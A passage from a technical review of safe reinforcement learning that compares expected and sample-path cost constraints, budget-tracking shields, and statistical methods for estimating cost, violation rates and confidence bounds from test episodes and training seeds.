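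For a single cost, the theorem behind the method has three assumptions. Some policy must have a long-run average cost strictly below $d$. The difference between the cost of a step and $d$ must never exceed some bound $B$ in size. And $\bar c_k$ must be an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average cost. If the agent always follows a policy that maximises the penalised reward for the current multiplier, then

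$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac1T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t \le d \quad\text{with probability one},$$

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right] \ge P^* - \frac{\eta B^2}{2} ,$$

where $P^*$ is the best long-run reward under the expected constraint. So the cost guarantee holds for individual runs, while the reward guarantee is an average over runs. The theorem doesn't say that the multiplier or the policy settles down. If the operator stops the updates, the agent may be left with a policy that stays in region 1 forever.

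The unbiasedness assumption rules out traps. Suppose the limit in Haviv's problem were 13% instead of 12.5%. Action a would satisfy the expected constraint with slack, but a run in regime 1 would still spend 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the multiplier. The theorem doesn't apply, because $\bar c_k$ in regime 1 is about 20%, while the policy's overall average is 12.5%. An appendix to the paper replaces this assumption with others, but the estimate must still become accurate as $T_0$ grows, which can't happen in a trap.

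A limit on the long-run average also lets the agent exceed the limit temporarily. If the multiplier starts at zero, the update rule implies that the total excess after $k$ updates is at most $T_0\lambda_k/\eta$. With $T_0 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, this bound is 500 when the multiplier is 5. A smaller $\eta$ brings the guaranteed reward closer to the optimum, but the agent reacts more slowly when it is over the limit.

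Ordinary Lagrangian training could also continue after deployment, but the policy would have to relearn its behaviour after each switch. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tried this on the three-region problem, $\lambda_1$ passed 1 about 8,000 updates before the policy changed. With the multiplier as an input, the policy switched immediately. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It did so in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

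Sootla and colleagues object that this construction is needlessly complicated, since an agent can track its accumulated cost directly. They also object that it is unclear whether the algorithm trains a policy that satisfies the constraint with probability one. The second objection is fair, because the multiplier method's theorem assumes an exact best response to every multiplier, and a trained neural network only approximates one. Their own theorem has the same weakness, because it requires an exactly optimal policy under an infinite penalty. The objection about complexity is weaker, because the two methods enforce different constraints. Sauté RL limits the total cost of each episode, while the multiplier method limits the average cost over an endless run and lets the agent recover after exceeding the limit.

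### Limiting the chance of leaving a safe set

For some hazards any cost at all is too much, but no policy can rule the hazard out completely. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the probability that a run ever leaves a set of safe states:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t = 0, \dots, T\right) \ge 1-\delta .$$

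The only history that matters here is whether the run has already left the safe set. Chen and colleagues use this information in training but don't add it to the state. In the better of their two estimators, actions after the first exit don't affect the safety part of the update.

This constraint holds if the mean number of unsafe steps per run is at most $\delta$, by Wachi and colleagues' bound on visits to unsafe states. Conversely, if the constraint holds, the mean is at most $\delta(T+1)$, because at most a share $\delta$ of runs have any unsafe steps and no run has more than $T+1$. For $\delta = 0.05$ and runs of 100 steps, a mean of at most 0.05 is sufficient for the constraint, and a mean of at most 5 is necessary.

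The limit of 0.05 is safe but can be wasteful. If an agent always spends ten steps outside the safe set when it leaves, the limit allows it to leave in only 0.5% of runs instead of 5%. Chen and colleagues bound the reward that this costs. Let $\hat P$ be the best reward under the strict limit on the mean, and let $\hat\lambda$ be the optimal multiplier on the share of time spent in the safe set. If the policy class can represent every policy, the best reward under the probabilistic constraint, $P$, satisfies

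$$\hat P \;\le\; P \;\le\; \hat P + \hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1} .$$

The training algorithm raises the multiplier when fewer than $1-\delta$ of the episodes are safe. The proof of compliance covers only the average across training policies, so, as with other average-iterate guarantees, an individual policy may still violate the constraint. In a test where a simulated spacecraft had to land without exceeding a speed limit, the target was 95% safe episodes. The better version of the method averaged 95.3% over ten training runs, compared with 89.0% for a limit on the mean and 84.3% without a constraint.

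On CarGoal1, a navigation task with a simulated car, their method had a safety score of 99% and a return of 14.6. A Lagrangian method that limited the mean cost had a safety score of 89% and a return of 7.9. Its safety scores had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 100% that average 89%, so some of them must have been close to zero and the rest close to 100%.

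An episode gives only one yes-or-no safety outcome, so estimates of how each action affects it are very noisy when episodes are long. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce the noise by scoring shorter windows of $N+1$ consecutive steps. They prove that the probabilistic constraint holds if the expected number of windows containing an unsafe step is at most $\delta$. This condition is the strict limit on the mean when $N=0$ and the probabilistic constraint when $N=T$.

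Values of $N$ in between can be much stricter than either. In an episode of 101 steps with $N = 50$, an unsafe step in the middle falls in all 51 windows, so the agent could be unsafe there in at most $\delta/51$ of runs. Their algorithm avoids this problem by using the windows only to reward safe behaviour and adjusting the multiplier according to whether whole episodes are safe. In tests with two simulated robots and three tasks, they report a better trade-off between reward and safety than with either of the original constraints.

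### A threshold on every action

The remaining budget can also govern a policy that has never seen it. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, adds a filter, called a shield, between the policy and the environment. If the agent has spent $C_t$ of its budget $d$ by step $t$ of an episode of $H$ steps, the basic threshold is

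$$\tau_t = \frac{d - C_t}{H - t} ,$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The shield lowers this threshold in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the policy proposes an action whose cost is above the threshold, the shield substitutes a safer one.

Tomashevskiy proves that the total cost stays within budget if the shield predicts costs correctly, an action below the threshold always exists, and the thresholds add up to no more than the budget. The last condition is unnecessary, because an action whose cost is at most $(d - C_t)/(H-t)$ can't use more than the remaining budget. The condition also fails for an agent that incurs no cost, because its threshold rises at every step and the thresholds add up to more than $d$.

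This rise makes the shield strictest at the start. With a budget of 25 collisions and 1,000 steps, the first threshold is 0.025, so the shield blocks any action that would cause a collision. If the agent has no collisions, the shield starts to permit them only in about the last 25 steps, and the agent could then collide at every step. In the example with two states and a budget of 5, the shield would keep the agent out of the costly state for the first half of the episode and then let it in. The rule makes more sense for small, graded costs, such as Tomashevskiy's measure of how close other vehicles are.

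*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also adds the remaining budget to the state, but it allows any action after which the agent can still stay within what is left, so the agent doesn't have to spread the budget evenly. In the two-state example, it could enter the costly state immediately. The paper proves that if the budget is sufficient in the current state, at least one allowed action exists.

Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic. The underlying policy was a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action.

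| Task | Collision rate, DQN alone | Collision rate with shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Highway | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Intersection | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Racetrack | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Average | 8.2% | 0.7% |

The policy was the same in both columns, so the improvement comes from the shield. The experiments include no shield with a fixed threshold, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from tracking the budget. The results cover collisions and distances to other vehicles, but not whether each episode stayed within its cost budget.

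### What tracking costs

If the budget is 25 and each cost is 1, the agent has to distinguish the 26 totals from 0 to 25 and the case where it is over budget, which multiplies the number of states by 27. Three such budgets would multiply it by almost 20,000. Neural networks can share what they learn across similar totals, so the growth is less severe, but Sootla and colleagues still expect this approach to need more training data than a Lagrangian method. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* cites work by McMahan and Zhu that includes hardness results for budgets that must be respected at every step with probability one.

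Under a probability-one limit, the agent must also save for the worst case. Suppose the last stage of a delivery costs 20 in one run in a thousand and nothing in the others. With a budget of 25, the agent can spend at most 5 in every run before that stage. Under the expected constraint, it could spend 24.98, because the last stage costs only 0.02 on average.

Sometimes no policy can guarantee staying within the budget. Sootla and colleagues mention Gaussian noise as a case that meets their continuity assumption, but if such noise can push the agent into any state, every policy has some chance of incurring enough cost to exceed the budget. An infinite penalty for exceeding it then makes all policies equally bad, so the agent can't use the penalty to choose between them.

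Mhamed and Gu analyse a small problem of this kind. A risky action earns 200 and keeps the episode within budget with probability 0.5, while a cautious one earns 20 and stays within budget with probability 0.7. If the method multiplies each reward by the eighth power of this probability, the risky action is worth 0.8 and the cautious one 1.2, so the agent chooses caution. With the fourth power it would choose the risky action, and as the power grows without limit both values shrink to zero. The designer therefore has to decide how much safety is worth when setting the power, although a budget was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

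An agent that tracks its accumulated cost needs an accurate measure of that cost after deployment. An ordinary constrained policy uses the cost signal only in training, so a faulty collision sensor on the deployed robot doesn't change its behaviour. If the sensor misses half of all collisions, a robot that tracks a budget of 25 collisions may cause about 50 before it registers that the budget is gone. If the sensor reports false collisions, the robot might stop working long before it has used its budget.

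## Estimating the two quantities from data

Even with a perfect sensor, a test covers only a few of the runs that a policy could produce, so any estimate of cost needs a margin of error. The size of that margin depends largely on what counts as one independent observation.

### Mean cost

Suppose a tester runs the policy for $N$ independent episodes, and episode $i$ costs $C_i$. The estimate of the expected cost and its standard error are

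$$\bar C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i , \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt N} ,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the episode costs. The true mean usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, where one episode in ten costs 100 and the others nothing, $s$ is about 30, so 100 episodes give a mean of about 10 with a standard error of 3.

The standard error comes from the same episodes as the mean, so it is too small when the test misses rare, costly ones. Suppose 1% of episodes cost 3,000 and the rest cost nothing. The true mean is 30, which is over a budget of 25. But 37% of 100-episode tests contain no costly episode, and these give a mean of 0 with a standard error of 0.

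Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem by using the range that costs could take instead of the spread in the sample. If an episode's cost must lie between 0 and $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true mean is at most

$$\bar C + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

With $B = 3{,}000$, a test of 100 episodes with zero cost gives an upper limit of 367 at 95% confidence, which is valid but not very useful. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality to policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. For one navigation policy, 10,000 episodes gave a mean cost of 29.28 and an upper limit of 44.28. The margin of 15 corresponds to costs between 0 and 1,000 and 90% confidence across nine noise settings at once. This margin is very conservative, because no distribution with that range and mean could have a standard error above 1.7 over 10,000 episodes. Reducing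 the margin to 1 would take 2.25 million episodes.

### Violation rate

Each episode either exceeds the budget or doesn't, so the number of violations follows a binomial distribution. If $k$ of $N$ episodes exceed the budget, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the rate $p$ at which a result this good would have a probability of only $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j} p^j (1-p)^{N-j} = \delta .$$

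If no violations occur in $N$ episodes, the upper confidence limit on the violation rate is $1-\delta^{1/N}$, at confidence level $1-\delta$. After 100 episodes without a violation, the 95% limit is still about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if it exceeds the budget or doesn't complete the task, so that a policy can't pass by ending every episode early. They calculate how many episodes a tester needs to run to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5%.

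| Failures in the test | Episodes needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 2 | 105 |
| 10 | 306 |
| 100 | 2,275 |

They also suggest saving effort by extending a test only while a pass still looks feasible, but the numbers in the table then no longer give 90% confidence. A policy with a true failure rate of exactly 5% has a 10% chance of passing after 45 episodes. If the tester responds to a failure by continuing to 77 episodes and then to 105, the chance of passing at one of the three checks rises to about 18%.

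The calculation also requires independent episodes. GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new noise for each one. If a tester instead ran a deterministic policy five times on each of 20 layouts, in a simulator with no randomness, the 100 episodes would contain only 20 independent results. Observing no violations would then be consistent with a violation rate of up to 14%.

The episodes used to choose a policy can't also be used to certify it. A policy that exceeds the budget in 10% of episodes will show no violations in 35% of ten-episode tests, so at least one of ten such policies will almost certainly look perfect. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten-episode tests to pick one saved policy from each training run, then evaluates that policy on 1,000 episodes. The algorithm in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*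 (2026) accepts a policy only if the upper limits from fresh runs are within the allowed probabilities. Otherwise it returns "unresolved", which is accurate because too little data can produce the same result as an unsafe policy.

A violation rate also depends heavily on the budget. The navigation policy with the mean cost of 29.28 passed GS and colleagues' test with a budget of 100, but it was trained with a limit of 25. Across nine settings with small adversarial disturbances, the upper bound on its failure rate averaged 3.3% for a budget of 100, 19.9% for 50 and 47.5% for 25.

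### The worst tenth

With 100 episodes, an estimate of CVaR for the worst tenth uses only ten observations. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the true value is 100, but a test with only seven costly episodes gives 70. The estimate is too low in 45% of tests and never too high, and it averages about 88. The spread among the ten observations doesn't show this error, and it is zero when all ten cost 100.

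*Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) proves a general bound. For costs between 0 and 1 and a tail fraction $\alpha$, the error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\alpha^2 N}} .$$

By this bound, estimating the worst tenth as accurately as the plain mean could take about 100 times as many episodes.

In Hou and colleagues' tests of BCPPO in August 2026, the worst 5% was a single episode out of 20. In 36% of such tests, none of the 20 episodes would be among the worst 5% that the policy produces in the long run. They used the same 20 random seeds to test every policy. This makes comparisons between policies fairer, but if those seeds happen to produce easy episodes, the tests will underestimate every policy's tail costs.

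### Long-run averages and correlated steps

A single run contains many steps, but they are not independent observations. The early steps also depend on where the run started. Both problems affect the agent that starts in the quiet room and changes rooms about once in a thousand steps. Its long-run average cost is 0.5, but a 10,000-step test gives 0.475 on average because of the quiet start. Discarding the first 2,000 steps reduces this bias to less than 0.001. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), written for simulations of fluids, follows the same order: it removes the initial transient, then measures the correlation in what remains. (The people nearby still bear the discarded costs, so a safety report should give them separately.)

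Let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between the costs of two steps that are $k$ steps apart, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the cost of one step. *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives the variance of the average over a long run of $T$ steps as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar c) \approx \frac{\sigma^2 \tau}{T} , \qquad \tau = 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \rho_k .$$

The run carries as much information about the average as $T/\tau$ independent steps. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.99 and the correlation decays geometrically, the sum is 99 and $\tau$ is 199, so 1,000 steps count as about five independent ones. The correlation decays much faster for the delivery robot that moves between a clear and a crowded corridor. Its $\tau$ is 4, so 1,000 steps count as 250. For the agent in the two rooms, $\tau$ is 999, so even 10,000 steps count as about ten. The standard error of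 its average cost is then about 0.16, while a formula that treats the steps as independent would give 0.005.

In practice the tester doesn't know the correlations. The method of batch means doesn't need them. It cuts the run into $b$ consecutive batches of $m$ steps and averages the cost within each. If $s_m$ is the standard deviation of the batch averages, the standard error of the overall average is $s_m/\sqrt b$. This works when the batches are much longer than $\tau$, because their averages are then almost independent. *Markov Chain Variance Estimation* (2024) describes the trade-off between the length of the batches, which controls the bias of the estimated variance, and their number, which controls its noise. *A Comparison of Methods for Computing Autocorrelation Time* (2010) uses $T^{1/3}$ batches of $T^{2/3}$ steps, or ten batches of 100 for a run of 1,000 steps and 100 batches of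 10,000 for a run of a million.

With the correlation of 0.99, batches of 100 steps are too short. For the 1,000-step run, batch means typically give a standard error of about $0.25\sigma$, while the true value is $0.42\sigma$. That is still much closer than the $0.03\sigma$ from treating the steps as independent. The method fails completely if the run is too short to show any variation. In the 1,000-step runs where the agent never leaves the quiet room, every batch has an average of 0, so the estimated standard error is also 0.

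### Regimes that the test misses

One very long run can give an accurate average for the regime it enters, but it contains no information about the other regimes. In Haviv's problem with action a, a run of a billion steps puts the share of bad time at either 20% or 5%, with a tiny standard error, although the expected share is 12.5%.

To estimate the expected cost, the tester needs many independent runs and must treat each run's average as one observation. If one run in eight follows the reckless policy (a cost of 0.45 per step) and the rest follow the cautious one (0.05), the run averages have a standard deviation of 0.13. Twenty runs therefore give a standard error of about 0.03, even if each lasts a million steps.

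One run whose average cost has settled well above the budget is enough to conclude that the policy violates the sample-path constraint, but no number of compliant runs can prove that the constraint holds with probability one. If a run has a 5% chance of entering a high-cost regime, 20 independent runs will all miss it 36% of the time. A tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

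With a fixed total number of steps, more runs mean shorter ones, and a short run may stop before it has settled. In *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) save steps by monitoring each simulated run and stopping it once it has very probably entered a regime. They also extend the method to long-run averages. To use it, the tester must know the smallest transition probability in the system. Suppose this is 0.001, and a run has visited one state 3,000 times without leaving a set of states. If that state had an exit from the set, the probability of missing it every time would be only 5%. Without a known minimum, the tester couldn't rule out an exit that the run takes once in a million visits. For a neural-network policy in the physical world, nobody is likely to know the minimum.

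### Episodes and training seeds

All these estimates concern one fixed policy. Rerunning the training algorithm with a different random seed produces another policy, which may be much more or less safe. A robot's owner mainly needs to know about the policy installed in it, while someone choosing a training method needs to know how results vary between seeds. GS and colleagues trained one policy per algorithm on each task, using one seed, and tested it on 10,000 episodes per noise setting. This is a sensible way to decide whether to accept a finished policy, but it can't show which algorithm usually produces safer ones.

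With $S$ seeds and $E$ episodes per seed, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seeds}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episodes}}^2}{S\,E} ,$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seeds}}$ is the standard deviation of the policies' true mean costs and $\sigma_{\text{episodes}}$ is that of episode costs under one policy. Suppose these are 10 and 30. Five seeds with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 4.7. Treating the 500 episodes as independent would give 1.4, and running endless episodes for the same five policies would only bring the true figure down to 4.5.

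*CRAX* trained its baseline methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks to find out how many seeds are enough. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval, averaged over reward and cost, was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a method is consistent.

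An average over seeds can also hide one bad policy. On a navigation task, Hou and colleagues report that the worst-5% cost of five BCPPO policies had a mean of 0.173 per step and a standard deviation of 0.361. Since costs can't be negative, this is only possible if one policy had a cost of about 0.8 and the other four averaged about 0.02 or less. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* guards against this by reporting the lowest safety rate of any seed. With its ten seeds, an overall rate of 99% could come from ten policies that are each 99% safe, or from nine that are always safe and one that fails in a tenth of its episodes.

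A bad seed may also be missing from the sample. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals, another type of binomial interval, to estimate how likely a new seed is to show a given behaviour. If none of 50 seeds shows it, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 7.1%. If none of five does, the same formula gives an upper limit of 43%.

### Predicted costs

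Many algorithms train a cost critic, a neural network that predicts the future cost of an action. Its predictions can be reported without running test episodes, but they tend to be too low for the actions that the policy prefers. Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 25, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the ten predictions will be about 17 on average. The critic also learns partly from its own predictions for later states, so these errors can build up.

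*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that SAC-Lagrangian severely underestimated cost and complied poorly with the cost limit. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) attribute constraint violations partly to biased cost estimates. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimation as a key factor in violations during training.

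*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why prediction errors matter more for cost than for reward. An agent that maximises reward only needs to rank its actions correctly, and an equal error in every prediction doesn't change the ranking. But a safe agent compares predicted cost with a fixed budget. If every prediction is 10 too low, a budget of 25 allows a true cost of 35.

A common remedy is to train several critics and act on a pessimistic combination of their predictions. In an experiment with a remote-controlled race car, where the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* kept the car safe throughout training by enforcing the limit across a group of critics. Enforcing it only on their mean prediction led to higher costs. Pessimism makes training safer, but the result is still a prediction, not a measurement. Hou and colleagues warn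 that the critics' predictions can agree because they share the same bias, and that the spread of those predictions is not the probability of a costly episode. Even a perfect critic usually predicts a discounted, expected cost, which doesn't determine the violation rate.

### Testing the policy that will run

Test episodes can also mislead if the tested policy differs slightly from the deployed one. Researchers often test a randomised policy by always taking its mean or most probable action, as Tetteh and Fleming did, and as Hou and colleagues did. For example, a delivery robot might take a fast route with a cost of 40 in 45% of episodes and a slow route with a cost of 10 in the rest. Its expected cost is 23.5, and it exceeds a budget of 25 in 45% of episodes. If researchers tested only its most probable action, they would record a mean cost of 10 and no violations.

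The error can also go the other way. A robot that swerves left or right around a pillar with equal probability may never hit it, while its mean action goes straight into the pillar. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) analyses a related case, in which some quantity must be close to a target at the end of a run. Removing the randomness can't increase the average violation if that quantity is a linear function of the actions (plus a constant), but it can if the function is curved. A successful test with random actions therefore certifies only the randomised policy. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also studies removing the randomness, but assumes that performance changes gradually with the policy, whereas near the pillar a small change in the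 action can matter a great deal. It is safest to test the policy exactly as it will run.

### Certificates from a known model

Someone who knows the transition probabilities can sometimes prove a limit on the long-run average cost without running the policy at all. Kordabad and colleagues developed certificates for this purpose in November 2026. Once the policy is fixed, the system is a Markov chain in which each state $x$ has a cost $c(x)$. To prove that the average is at most $\rho$, the certificate assigns a number $h(x)$ to every state so that

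$$\rho + h(x) \;\ge\; c(x) + \mathbb{E}\left[h(x') \mid x\right] ,$$

where $x'$ is the next state. Roughly, $h(x)$ is the extra cost to expect from state $x$, compared with paying $\rho$ at every step. Adding up the inequality over $N$ steps from a starting state $x_0$ gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c(x_t)\right] \;\le\; \rho + \frac{h(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[h(x_N)]}{N} .$$

With finitely many states, the last term shrinks to zero.

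The delivery robot with two corridors makes a simple example. It goes from clear to crowded with probability 0.1 and back with probability 0.3, and each crowded step costs 1. Set $h = 0$ for the clear corridor and $h = v$ for the crowded one. The two inequalities are

$$\rho \ge 0.1v , \qquad \rho + v \ge 1 + 0.7v .$$

For $\rho = 0.25$, setting $v = 2.5$ satisfies both conditions, which proves that the long-run average is at most 0.25. No certificate exists for $\rho = 0.2$, because $v$ would have to be at most 2 and at least 2.67.

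The inequality must hold in every state, including states in regimes that a test might miss. With finitely many states, a certificate therefore bounds the average cost of every regime, which proves that both the sample-path and expected constraints hold. In Haviv's problem with action a, the lowest limit that has a certificate is 20%, not 12.5%.

With infinitely many states, $h$ can grow so fast that the last term doesn't vanish. Kordabad and colleagues describe a queue in which a false lower bound passes the one-step check in every state. Earlier methods ruled this out with a condition on how $h$ grows over time, which can't be checked one state at a time. The new certificates replace that condition with extra conditions that each involve only a state and its possible successors.

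The certificates are sound, meaning that any limit with a certificate is true. For a large class of systems they are also complete, meaning that every true limit has a certificate. Completeness requires that the system can get from any state to any other, and that its mean return times and the mean size of its steady-state cost are finite. Even then, a search may not find the certificate, because it usually covers only functions of a certain form. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the limit is false.

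Kordabad and colleagues tested the method on a controller that receives its measurements over an unreliable channel. With 30% of the messages lost, the long-run average cost was 0.08974. Fairly simple certificates proved that it was between 0.08970 and 0.287, so the upper limit was more than three times the actual cost. Proving the exact value required solving a further equation. The average over 200 simulated runs of 100,000 steps was 0.08972, which is closer to the exact value than the simple upper limit but is not a proven bound.

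In their example of an average that never settles, blocks of zeros and ones keep doubling in length. The completeness result does not cover this example because the system never returns to a state. A test would give an average of 0.67 if it stopped after 1,023 steps and 0.33 if it stopped after 2,047. Soundness still applies, so no certificate can prove an upper limit below 2/3 or a lower limit above 1/3.

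## What reporting both figures shows, and what it leaves out

Compliance on every run guarantees compliance in expectation only if both figures use the same cost, horizon and budget. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 1 at each of its first 100 steps and none afterwards. Every run has a long-run average cost of 0, but the discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.99$, rescaled to a per-step value, is 0.63. With a budget of 0.1 per step, every run satisfies the long-run constraint, but the expected discounted cost exceeds the budget.

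Even when both figures are measured on the same terms, a mean cost within budget does not imply that every run complies. Hardly any tester can show that every run complies, so most people tolerate a small violation rate. Meeting that limit then doesn't guarantee a mean cost within budget, and a mean cost within budget doesn't guarantee meeting the limit. For example, if 5% of episodes cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, the policy meets a 5% limit on the violation rate, but its mean cost is 50 against a budget of 25.

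### Reading the two together

The pair does limit something that neither figure limits alone. Let $m$ be the mean cost of an episode and $p$ the violation rate. When costs can't be negative, the violating episodes contribute at most $m$ to the mean, so

$$\text{average cost of a violating episode} \le \frac{m}{p} , \qquad \text{excess cost} \le m - p\,d .$$

If the mean cost per episode is 10 and 10% of episodes violate the constraint, those episodes have an average cost of at most 100. If only 1% violate it, their average cost can be as high as 1,000, so a lower violation rate with the same mean allows much worse accidents.

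The table gives the four possible results for a budget of 25 and a tolerated violation rate of 5%.

| Mean cost | Violation rate | Example | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within budget | Tolerable | Every episode costs 15 | The policy complies on both. Check that it does its task, and how bad any rare violations are |
| Within budget | Too high | 10% of episodes cost 100, the rest 0 (mean 10) | Cheap episodes offset costly ones. Find out what the costly ones have in common |
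| Over budget | Tolerable | 5% of episodes cost 1,000, the rest 0 (mean 50) | A few severe failures account for the excess. Investigate them one by one |
| Over budget | Too high | Every episode costs 40 | The policy is too costly in general, or no useful policy can meet the budget |

The second row also covers the policy whose cost is 26 in 96% of its episodes. Training with a slightly lower budget would fix that policy, but it would do little for one with rare, very high-cost episodes, such as the CPO policy in Tetteh and Fleming's October 2026 study. If the tolerated rate is zero, the third row can't occur, because the mean can't exceed the budget unless at least one episode does. A tester who gets that result has made a mistake, perhaps by using a discounted cost for one figure and an undiscounted cost for the other.

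### Methods that rank differently

The experiments in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, show how often the two figures disagree. An in-context agent is a neural network that adapts to a new task by taking the record of its earlier episodes as input, without changing its parameters. Safe AD learns to do this by imitating the histories of a teacher that searches for the task and then carries it out within the remaining budget. A-Lag adds a multiplier that makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, and updates it after each episode. CDT, a third method, takes a target return and a budget as inputs.

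In two of the tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, a simulated robot has to run without knowing the speed limit, and it incurs a cost when it exceeds the limit. The team trained three models per method and tested each model on 30 unseen speed limits, with 15 deployments of ten episodes per limit. Every deployment had its own budget, drawn between 0 and 15. The last column below is the excess cost divided by the violation rate.

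| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost | Average overshoot when over budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 207 | 3.70 | 12.3% | 2.46 | 20 |
| | A-Lag | 219 | 3.59 | 15.8% | 1.99 | 13 |
| Ant | Safe AD | 351 | 5.55 | 35.6% | 2.17 | 6 |
| | A-Lag, multiplier off | 289 | 3.54 | 21.0% | 1.56 | 7 |
| | A-Lag | 286 | 4.08 | 18.4% | 2.23 | 12 |
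| | CDT | 387 | 43.24 | 36.4% | 40.5 | 111 |

In HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD but went over budget more often. The difference in mean cost is weak evidence, because A-Lag's was lower in only two of the three seeds and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. The safer conclusion is that the two methods had practically the same mean cost but different violation rates. In Ant, A-Lag went over budget less often than Safe AD but by larger amounts, so their excess cost was almost the same.

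Switching the multiplier on and off in Ant is a cleaner comparison because both settings use the same trained weights. The multiplier lowered the violation rate and raised the mean cost, and the interval for each change excludes zero. However, the intervals account for variation across test tasks but not across training seeds, and most of the rise in cost came from one seed.

The last row shows that CDT's violation rate in Ant was almost the same as Safe AD's, but its mean cost was nearly eight times as high. Violation rates alone would have made the two look equally safe.

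Such disagreements can also occur under a fixed budget. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new rule for adjusting the multiplier and compares it with PID control, an older rule, using a budget of 25. On the Swimmer task, all four finished policies had a mean cost within budget, but their violation rates ranged from 12% to 38%. With PID control, TRPO had a lower mean cost than PPO (21.3 against 22.4) but a higher violation rate (38% against 28%).

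### What papers report

Most papers still follow a convention that dates from Safety Gym in 2019. Eckel and colleagues describe its main figures as the mean return, the mean cost of an episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps. *SafeDreamer* (2023) uses all three and calculates the first two from ten test episodes of 1,000 steps. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) replaces the cost rate with the total cost during training, under the name "cost regret". *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) divides the mean cost by the limit, so any value up to 1.00 complies.

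None of these figures distinguishes a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode from one with a cost of 100 in every tenth episode. Adding a standard deviation doesn't necessarily help. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (October 2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of episode cost across six training seeds, with a budget of 25. If all six seeds produced the policy with a cost of 100 in every tenth episode, and the tests included enough episodes, the standard deviation across seeds would be close to zero.

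Some papers from 2026 add other measures, such as the cumulative violation in *CRAX*. *CAPSULE* (2026) counts violations. In its Hopper task, TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than the other methods but also had the most violations, which shows why the count should be reported with the return.

### What "violation rate" means

Papers define violation rates differently, so readers have to check what each one counted. *Algorithm Distillation* counts complete test episodes whose total cost exceeds the budget, whereas Zhang and colleagues' main results count training episodes, most of which come from policies that nobody will deploy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, count a test episode as a violation if it incurs any safety penalty, which amounts to a budget of zero. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning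 toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) measures the share of steps that incur a cost, which it calls the "cost rate". In *CSPO* (2026), the "violation frequency" is the share of training epochs in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit, excluding the first 30% of training.

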